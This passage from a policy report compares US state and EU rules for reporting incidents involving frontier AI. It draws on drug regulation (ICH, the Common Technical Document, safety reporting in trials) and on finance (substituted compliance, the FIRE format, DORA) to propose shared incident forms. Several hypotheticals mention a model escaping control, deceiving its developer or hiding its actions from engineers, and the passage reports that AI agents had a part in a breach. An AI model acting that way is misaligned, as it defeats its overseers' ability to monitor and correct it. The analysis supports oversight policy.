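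Other requirements would be harder to compare. Illinois makes a developer publish a redacted audit report, while a federal law might require a complete report that only officials could read. The public would learn more under the Illinois rule and officials would learn more under the federal one. A developer could not tell which was "more protective" until a court or an agency decided, and would have to comply with both in the meantime.

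The equivalence clauses would be more useful under a federal floor than under a ban on state reporting duties, because a ban would leave nothing for a federal report to replace. Under a floor, many state duties would remain, and designation would let developers satisfy them with one report. The FRONTIER Act would be a serious candidate for designation because it combines incident reporting with outside reviews. Whether it met Illinois's audit condition would depend on how closely the reviewers had to examine incident reporting.

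### Federal policy against foreign rules

Some American officials see a conflict between federal policy and foreign regulation. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the FTC, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that a company might break US consumer protection law if it censored Americans or weakened their privacy or security to comply with foreign rules. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws on online safety and surveillance, but did not mention the AI Act.

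The strongest argument for a true conflict between frontier AI laws would involve manipulation. A company that signed the EU's Code might train its model to refuse requests for election propaganda and sell the same model in Ohio. An FTC chair could accuse the company of censoring Americans to please the EU.

This still isn't a true conflict, because the EU's rules don't require the company to restrict its American version. It could offer a different configuration in the United States, as developers already do when they give some customers fewer safeguards. It could also keep one version and list the restriction in its release report, as the state laws require for general limits on use. Disclosing the restriction would rebut a claim that the company had deceived its customers, though the FTC could still argue that the practice was unfair. A letter from the chair also isn't a law, so a company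 that disregarded it would break US law only if the conduct itself was illegal.

The letter is better evidence that complying with one law can create liability under another. If the AI Office asks for the logs of an incident and the company sends thousands of conversations that include American users' names, the FTC could accuse the company of breaking its own privacy promises. The company should remove the names before sending the logs.

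### Is there a patchwork?

In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The technology industry also objects to the patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

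Those figures have little bearing on frontier AI. When CCIA published its estimate in November 2025, a governor had signed only one of the three frontier laws, SB 53. The $600 billion estimate covers state AI laws in general and rests on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI.

The three frontier laws match closely, including in their thresholds and their definitions of a reportable incident. Davis Wright Tremaine believes the states harmonised the main duties on purpose.

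The complaint is stronger about administration. A developer will report to four state offices, pay two sets of fees, renew disclosure statements on two schedules and hire an auditor for one state. These tasks cost little compared with training a frontier model, but even the incident reports would add noticeable work for the three-person legal team of a company like Dunmore, the hypothetical developer with $300 million in revenue. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, makes a similar point about small businesses in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The frontier laws spare smaller companies most of the work, so his point applies better to other AI laws.

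The laws could also diverge. New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, and California's governor wants to widen the definition of a reportable incident. Unlike California and Illinois, New York lets its cities pass their own rules. A failed Utah bill used the same thresholds as the three existing laws but would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. Democrats have also just taken full control of six more state governments.

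Developers therefore have a weak case that today's frontier AI laws contradict one another, but a reasonable one that Congress or the states should stop such laws from multiplying. The states could do much of this without Congress. If each state accepted an incident report already filed in another state under an equivalent law, a developer could meet every state's reporting requirement by filing one report and sending a copy to each office.

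## Drug approval: one application format for many regulators

A drug company can apply to sell a new medicine in the United States and the EU by sending nearly the same file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and each agency then reaches its own conclusion. Companies also report dangerous reactions in clinical trials to many governments under common deadlines. AI developers and their regulators could borrow more from this reporting system than from the application file.

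### The Common Technical Document

Governments began checking new medicines before sale at different times, often after a disaster. In 1955, polio vaccine from the American company Cutter contained live virus and left 200 people permanently paralysed, and in Europe the turning point was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects (Dellepiane, *History of ICH*, 2018). Because governments wrote their rules separately, a company might have to run extra trials to sell a drug in another region (EUPATI, *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*).

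In 1990 regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies help write its guidelines, but a guideline has no force until a regulator adopts it. ICH agreed on a shared application format, the Common Technical Document, on 8 November 2000, according to EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)*. Europe and Japan made the format compulsory in July 2003. The FDA only recommended it at first, and did not require the electronic version for new drugs until 2017. By early 2025 the EU and ten countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, accepted the electronic version, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*.

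| Module | Contents | Same for every regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application form, proposed label and other local paperwork | No |
| 2 | Summaries and overviews of the evidence | Yes |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and checks its quality | Yes |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
| 5 | Studies in people | Yes |

Module 1 differs by region because local law controls its contents. *M4* (2011), a summary of the FDA's guidance, lists the application form and the proposed label among the contents of Module 1. A label must be in the local language and can claim only what the local regulator accepts.

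The CTD specifies where a company puts its evidence but not how much it needs. EUPATI's *Format of the Submission* notes that the format doesn't indicate which studies will win approval. ICH covered methods in separate guidelines, and by 1998, before it agreed on the CTD, it had agreed on how to run trials and analyse their results.

### One application, two decisions

Biogen, an American company, applied to the FDA and the EMA for approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and the agencies reached different decisions (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*). Biogen had stopped both of its large trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work, and later analyses of the data were inconsistent. The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared plaques from the brain, which the agency accepted as a sign of likely benefit, but required Biogen to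 confirm the benefit in another trial. The EMA recommended refusal because it found too little evidence that clearing plaques helped patients and was worried about abnormalities on brain scans.

| Part of the application | What the agencies share | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Modules 2 to 5 | Module 1 |
| Evidence | Usually the same main trials | Newer data that only one agency receives |
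| Questions | Often the same concerns | Each agency's list of questions and timetable |
| Decision | Nothing | The FDA decides alone. The EMA advises and the European Commission decides |
| Label | The company may propose the same use | Each regulator settles the final wording |
| Fees | Nothing | Each agency charges its own. The FDA's was about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data in its 2025 financial year |

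The FDA has also declined to approve drugs that were approved in Europe. In 2021 the EMA approved roxadustat for anaemia in kidney disease, while the FDA wanted another trial because of the risk of blood clots. The FDA also turned down bulevirtide, a hepatitis drug already on sale in Europe, because of concerns about its manufacturing and delivery.

### How often the regulators agree

The EMA and FDA rarely reach opposite decisions on the same drug application. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*, Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2019) compared 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 that both agencies had decided. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91% of cases and their final decisions in 98%. The researchers worked for the two agencies, so they were judging their own employers' decisions, but they relied mostly on public documents.

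Some of the early disagreements came from differences in procedure. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the agencies raised very similar scientific concerns. The EMA can pause its review while a company gathers more data. The FDA more often declined the first application and approved a second one, usually on data the EMA had already seen in its first review.

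The agencies agree less often on which patients may take a drug. Kühler, Bujar and colleagues, in *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances*, studied 52 drugs that companies had filed with both agencies within 91 days, so the evidence was probably the same. For 33 of these drugs, the company had asked both agencies to approve the same use, and the agencies approved the same use for 24 (73%).

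*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examines cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on preliminary evidence. The EMA later relied on the same trials in 24 cases. It used the same main measure of benefit as the FDA, but analysed a different group of patients in 67% of these cases and data from a different date in 88%. The EMA's data were typically about six months newer.

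According to the EMA, EMA and FDA decisions differed most often because the agencies drew different conclusions about how well a drug worked, and next most often because the data differed. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA saw more mature results.

A common application format doesn't make companies apply to every regulator. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, traced 814 FDA approvals for rare diseases and found that 271, or a third, had no EU authorisation by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only 9 of these. By ruling out other explanations, the researchers concluded that companies had never applied to the EMA for most of the rest.

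None of the studies compares applications from before and after the CTD's introduction, so they don't show how much time or money it saves. The closest evidence is from Kühler's team, who found that for 52 of the 82 drugs approved in both the US and Europe, companies filed the two applications within three months of each other. That would be harder with two different files, but without figures from the 1990s nobody can tell how much the shared format contributed. Decisions still come at different times. In the same study, the median approval time was 319 days at the FDA and 409 in Europe, including the time companies spent answering questions.

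Relying on another regulator's work may not speed up a decision. Australia's regulator can base its assessment on a trusted foreign review. Kim and colleagues found five Australian cancer approvals that matched the FDA's in every respect they measured. Those five took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the other Australian approvals, but five cases are too few to settle the question.

### Safety reports from clinical trials

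ICH's rules on reporting dangerous drug reactions are the closest parallel to AI incident reports. They apply while companies are still testing a drug and require no decision about approval. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) contains the common text. A reaction is "serious" if, for example, it kills a patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or disables them. A company must report a serious reaction quickly if it is also unexpected and the drug may have caused it.

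Suppose a trial volunteer dies of liver failure, and on 1 March 2027 the company learns that its drug may be responsible. It has seven days, until 8 March, to tell regulators and eight more days to send a fuller report. If the volunteer had recovered after a hospital stay, the company would have had 15 days for its first report.

An AI developer has no single timetable of this kind. If its model escaped control and killed someone, its deadlines for reporting the incident would range from three days in New York and Illinois to 15 days in California.

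The first drug report needs only an identifiable patient, a suspected drug, someone who reported the case, and an event that meets the definition. ICH also created E2B, a standard electronic record for a single case, with fixed fields for the patient, the drug, the reaction and the outcome. A company's software can send that record to several regulators' databases, though regulators can add their own fields.

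Some local differences remain. Australia adopted the text "with annotations", according to TGA's *ICH Topic E 2 A*, and the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials found fundamental differences between the EU, the United States and Japan in what companies must tell the doctors running a trial. But because the definition and deadlines are shared, a company can usually decide just once whether a case is urgent.

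ICH also created a common yearly report on the safety of drugs in trials. Its draft, *E2F Development Safety Update Report*, bases each year's date on when the first country authorised a trial and gives the company 60 days from that date to submit the report. California, New York and Illinois could do the same with their summaries of risk from internal use by agreeing on one date and one form.

The drug definition would need to change to suit AI. A trial's paperwork lists the known reactions, and the company uses that list to decide whether a reaction is unexpected. A system card could list a model's known faults in the same way, but a developer could then avoid reporting an incident by listing the behaviour in advance. An AI version should require developers to report any serious event, expected or not.

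### What an AI file could copy

An AI version of the CTD could put New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements in a first module specific to each jurisdiction. The shared modules could hold the summaries from the system card, the account of training and security from the EU model report, and the full test results. A counterpart to Module 5 would contain little, because AI developers don't run large controlled trials on the public before release. The nearest equivalent is what they learn from how people use the model after release.

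The bigger obstacle to a common format for AI is measurement. The FDA and the EMA could disagree about aducanumab in detail because both understood what the trials had measured. If one AI developer tested whether its model helps with biological weapons by asking it exam questions, and another asked novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help, both could report the results under "biological risk", but a regulator couldn't tell from them which model was more dangerous. ICH agreed on trial methods before it agreed on an application format, and AI regulators would probably have to agree on test methods first too.

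Drug regulators read the file because they must decide whether to approve the drug. None of the four frontier AI laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release, so a long AI file might go largely unread. But the lack of an approval step also removes one difficulty of a shared file, since two governments couldn't disagree over whether to approve a model, as the FDA and the EMA did over aducanumab.

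Confidentiality rules also differ between drugs and AI. Companies submit drug applications in confidence, and regulators publish their reviews later. Kühler's team couldn't compare six drugs because the FDA had blacked out part of the requested use in its public reviews. The state AI laws require publication and the EU mostly doesn't, so a shared AI file would need a public and a confidential version of most parts.

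Finally, ICH brought together agencies that already employed specialists to review drugs. Cal OES mainly deals with emergencies, and New York's AI office has barely begun. The EU's AI Office could probably use a full technical file now. The state agencies might get more from a good summary and the right to request the full file.

### Proposals to regulate AI like medicine

The best-known proposal would copy the approval requirement, not the common application format. In October 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said that a drug maker must first convince the FDA, at a cost of around $1 billion, and that AI should face at least that requirement (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

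Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, also cites drug trials as proof that dangerous industries need independent checks, and argues that AI has no equivalent. This slightly overstates the contrast, because drug companies pay for most of their own trials. The independent check comes from the FDA, whose reviewers can reanalyse the data and inspect trial sites.

Reviews as slow as those for drugs would be hard to apply to AI. At the median speeds Kühler's team found, a model submitted on 1 September 2026 would be approved in the US in July 2027 and in Europe in October 2027. By then, its developer would probably have a newer model. Supporters of slower AI development might welcome the delay, but a long review of each update would also delay safety fixes, leaving the faulty version in use.

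Leaders of AI companies have proposed quicker systems based on other industries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to drugs, cars and aircraft, but he wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would give it models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first (TechCentral, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*).

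All these plans need a standard for passing. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026, said that nobody, including the US government, knew what a developer had to show before it could release a powerful model. It predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request until a standard existed. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within weeks, but developers still had no published test to prepare for. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, discusses a plan to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

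Copying ICH would also mean giving the industry a role in writing the standards. Companies know which tests are practical, and they are more likely to use a format they helped design. But few developers build the most capable models, so each would have more influence than a single drug company has in ICH. Lau and Seifert warn that the FDA's dependence on industry fees, which paid for 69.2% of its human drug budget in 2024, may already give companies too much influence over how it works. An AI standards body funded by the companies it tests would have the same problem, so regulators should have the final vote on its standards.

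ICH has one clear advantage over the Hassabis plan, which is that China already takes part. China's drug regulator joined in 2017 and kept its own power to approve or refuse drugs. The Hassabis plan doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. A government can more easily accept a shared incident form that leaves its powers intact than a foreign body that decides which models its companies may release.

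## Finance: recognising foreign rules and sharing one incident format

Drug regulators share an application format but judge each drug separately. Financial regulators sometimes go further and let a company follow a foreign rule instead of their own. They have also written a common format for incident reports that leaves each regulator's rules unchanged. The AI Office and the US states could probably agree on a common incident format under their existing laws, but accepting each other's rules would take new legislation.

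### Accepting a foreign rule

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Dealers that do enough business with American customers must register with American regulators, even if they are based abroad. A dealer in Frankfurt can therefore face German and American rules for the same business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees swaps tied to a single company's shares or debt, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees most others.

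Both regulators allow "substituted compliance", which lets a dealer meet an American requirement by obeying a comparable foreign one. The SEC intends this to reduce duplication and inconsistency, so that firms can use their existing systems.

A foreign regulator or a dealer starts the process by applying to the SEC. Under Rule 3a71-6, the SEC compares the scope and aims of the two sets of rules, which don't have to match word for word, and considers how well the foreign authority supervises firms and punishes breaches. Before it agrees, the SEC must have a supervision and enforcement arrangement with that authority, and assurance that no foreign law would keep it from inspecting the dealer's records. A country with a law like China's Data Security Law would struggle to give that assurance.

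The CFTC has a similar power over capital (the money a firm must hold to absorb losses) and financial reporting under its Rule 23.106. The CFTC considers whether the foreign rules achieve comparable results.

### The German order

In December 2020 the SEC approved an application from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2020) let German dealers follow German and EU rules on risk control, internal supervision, customer protection and record-keeping.

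The SEC's order did not cover capital or margin (the collateral that protects each side if the other defaults) for dealers that no American banking regulator supervises, and BaFin had not asked for that. Such a dealer could keep its records under German rules but still had to follow the SEC's capital rules. BaFin submitted an amended application in August 2021, and the SEC later amended its order.

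The SEC's second determination, for French dealers, was the first to include capital and margin, according to Patel's *SEC Grants Substituted Compliance Determination for France*. The SEC also made an arrangement with the two French supervisors on supervision and enforcement.

American regulators still want information directly from foreign dealers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Specifies Financial Reporting Conditions for Non-U.S. SBSDs* explains that those without an American banking regulator must send the SEC a financial report within 35 days of the end of each month.

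The CFTC (2024) approved similar arrangements for dealers in Japan, Mexico, the United Kingdom, and two EU countries, France and Germany. According to regalert.today's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024), the conditions of the EU order include monthly and annual reports, prompt notice of serious problems or changes in the home country's rules, and membership of an American self-regulatory body. The EU has separate capital rules for investment firms, so one determination was not enough. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers* describes a later order for French dealers under those rules.

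California could adopt this approach for AI incidents if its legislature allowed it. If a model escaped control and injured someone, for example, Cal OES could reasonably accept a copy of the EU report, because the EU Code's deadlines for serious harm to health and for deaths are at least as strict as California's, and reports under the Code include more detail.

Cal OES could not accept an EU report in place of its own when a model deceives its developer without harming anyone, because the EU may not require a report. It would have to exclude those incidents from recognition, much as the SEC excluded capital requirements, and developers would keep reporting them directly to California.

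Safety frameworks would be harder to compare than capital rules. Capital rules produce figures that a regulator can check against its own, while a framework may commit a developer only to "appropriate" safeguards. Incident reporting is a better place to start because officials can compare deadlines and required contents line by line.

### One format for incidents

In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a common format for reporting incidents, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*. It addresses a problem much like the one AI developers now have. Each authority had developed its own reporting rules, so a bank with branches in several countries might have to describe one computer failure on several forms while its staff were trying to fix it.

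FIRE defines 87 pieces of information, of which 39 are optional. Its four groups correspond fairly closely to what the AI laws request.

| Part of a FIRE report | What the firm explains | Closest item in the AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting details | Who is reporting, and to which authorities | No direct equivalent among the states' four items |
| Incident details | What happened, when, and how the firm found out | Date and description, in the states and the EU |
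| Impact assessment | Who suffered harm, and how badly | Resulting harm, in the EU |
| Incident closure | The cause, the lessons and the repairs | Root cause and response, in the EU |

A firm fills in the report in three phases: initial, intermediate and final. It can address one report to several authorities at once if they are all at the same phase. The report lists the authorities that received earlier versions, so a later recipient can see who has already been told. An authority can also forward the report to another, but the FSB advises having an information-sharing arrangement first.

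For an AI developer, the list of recipients would be convenient but could add legal risk. If a developer reported an incident to the AI Office in March and to California in May, the list would show California that the developer knew enough to file in March. But California would probably find that out in an investigation anyway.

FIRE does not set common deadlines or decide which incidents a firm must report. This made agreement easier, but a firm still has to check every country's rules. Its definition of an operational incident requires an "adverse impact", which would exclude a case in which a model hid its actions from its developer but caused no harm. An AI version would need a wider definition, and fields for the model involved and for internal use.

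### Adoption in Britain

The FSB can't make anyone use FIRE, and it doesn't collect reports itself. The clearest adoption so far is in the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England have agreed on a single incident-reporting regime that applies from 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026).

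According to *Operational resilience* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority first proposed three separate reports for each incident. After comments from firms, it replaced them with one form that a firm completes in three phases, removed some fields and made more of them optional. The authorities share the reports automatically, so a firm files only once.

Smaller firms get a much shorter form. TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules* counts 16 fields, including a severity rating taken from FIRE, and notes that the FCA expects the report within 24 hours of the firm deciding that an incident qualifies. A 16-field form can't include all 48 items that are essential under FIRE at some phase, so Britain has adopted the format only in part.

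Firms supported the common format but doubted the estimated cost. Some told the Prudential Regulation Authority that complying with the EU's equivalent had cost much more than the regulator's estimate for the British rules. The regulator kept its estimate because nobody supplied new figures. It is too early to know who was right. The Financial Stability Board plans a workshop in 2027 to review how authorities and firms have used its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE).

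### DORA and the EU's single entry point

The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA goes further than FIRE because it is binding law and sets the trigger, the deadlines and the form. A firm must report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The firm files with one national authority, which passes the information on to the EU's financial supervisors.

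DORA doesn't replace other EU laws on reporting incidents. If thieves steal customers' data from a bank, the bank must also notify the data protection authority under the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. A company would file on one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the website would send the report to the right authorities.

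In *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 presentation to member states, European Commission officials called the entry point merely a "tool/conduit". They planned to have it ready 18 months after the law took effect, with a possible extension to 24. They estimated that it would cost €6 million to build, plus €500,000 for each law added later.

In a joint paper, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued that an EU-level portal would add complexity and disrupt how national authorities handle reports. The Commission had already told member states in its February presentation that companies would keep direct contact with those authorities and that the portal could work without storing reports centrally.

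On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed to replace the EU portal with one entry point in each member state, supported by an EU-level information point (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The Council also wants to give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach, and to require a report only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk. These changes are not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

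The Commission's proposal did not include AI Act incidents. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the proposal would affect, and the AI Act is not among them. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". Lewis Silkin's account of the Council's version refers only to cyber and data incidents.

A developer that loses model weights and customer data in the same theft would therefore still report it separately to the AI Office and a data protection authority. The Council's plan would also make it harder to add the AI Act later, because developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office in Brussels and an EU portal would have suited them better than 27 national ones.

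In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks legislators to add the AI Act, require one template and settle on a 72-hour deadline. The template and deadline would help AI developers, but the association also wants the 72 hours to begin only when a company confirms an incident. That would be a poor rule for AI. OpenAI, for example, did not confirm its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach until weeks after its staff saw the first warning signs.

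### The American count of 52 rules

The United States has the same problem within its federal government. In 2022 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a council to coordinate federal rules on reporting cyberattacks. In its September 2023 report, the council counted 52 requirements in force or proposed, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023) divides these into 45 active requirements at 22 agencies and seven more that the council expected.

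The council recommended a standard definition of a reportable incident and a common form, Federal News Network reported. It also suggested shared deadlines and asked Congress to remove legal barriers to a common system. The council drew on 33 departments and agencies (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*). It could still only recommend changes, because many agencies work under their own statutes.

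The main result since then has been another reporting rule. DHS proposed it for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2024 and planned to finish it by October 2025, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. In 2025 DHS postponed the final version to May 2026.

The 2022 law behind that rule exempts a company from reporting to DHS if the company must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. The exemption applies only if DHS and that agency have signed an agreement and can pass reports to each other.

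### What the AI Office and the states lack

| What regulators need | In finance | Between the AI Office and the US states |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between supervisors | Arrangements on supervision and enforcement | No published agreement on frontier safety is known |
| Legal power to defer | SEC Rule 3a71-6 and CFTC Rule 23.106 | None, since the states' equivalence clauses cover only federal standards |
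| Shared definitions | Comparable rules for substituted compliance, common fields for FIRE | The three states share a definition, but the EU's differs |

The AI Office cooperates with foreign authorities, mostly on research and testing, but this gives companies no credit for reports filed elsewhere. The Commission signed an administrative arrangement between the office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*). The EU also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, in which the federal government represents the United States.

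California and the EU have also worked together on labels for AI-generated content, which help people spot deepfakes (Miller, 2026, *California, EU align on AI transparency standards to verify content*). That work doesn't cover escaped models or stolen weights, but the contacts behind it could be useful.

A state would also have to be careful in making an agreement with the EU, because the US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. States do sign many non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, and California has signed several on climate policy. A memorandum on incident forms would probably be safe, but a federal government that opposes state AI laws might still challenge it.

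AI regulators will take longer to trust each other's supervision than to agree on paperwork. The SEC could look at BaFin's long record of supervising banks before relying on it. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and New York's office has no reporting duties to enforce until January, so neither can yet show the other how it handles a developer that files late or leaves something out.

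A common form requires much less trust than recognising foreign rules, because each authority still receives its own report and applies its own law. The authorities could publish one form based on the Code's list, with a box for each recipient, and let the developer choose which to tick. After a theft of model weights that injured nobody, the developer would tick only the AI Office. If a model had hidden its actions from the developer's engineers without causing harm, the developer would tick the state offices. If an escaped model had killed someone, the developer would tick every box and file within 72 hours.
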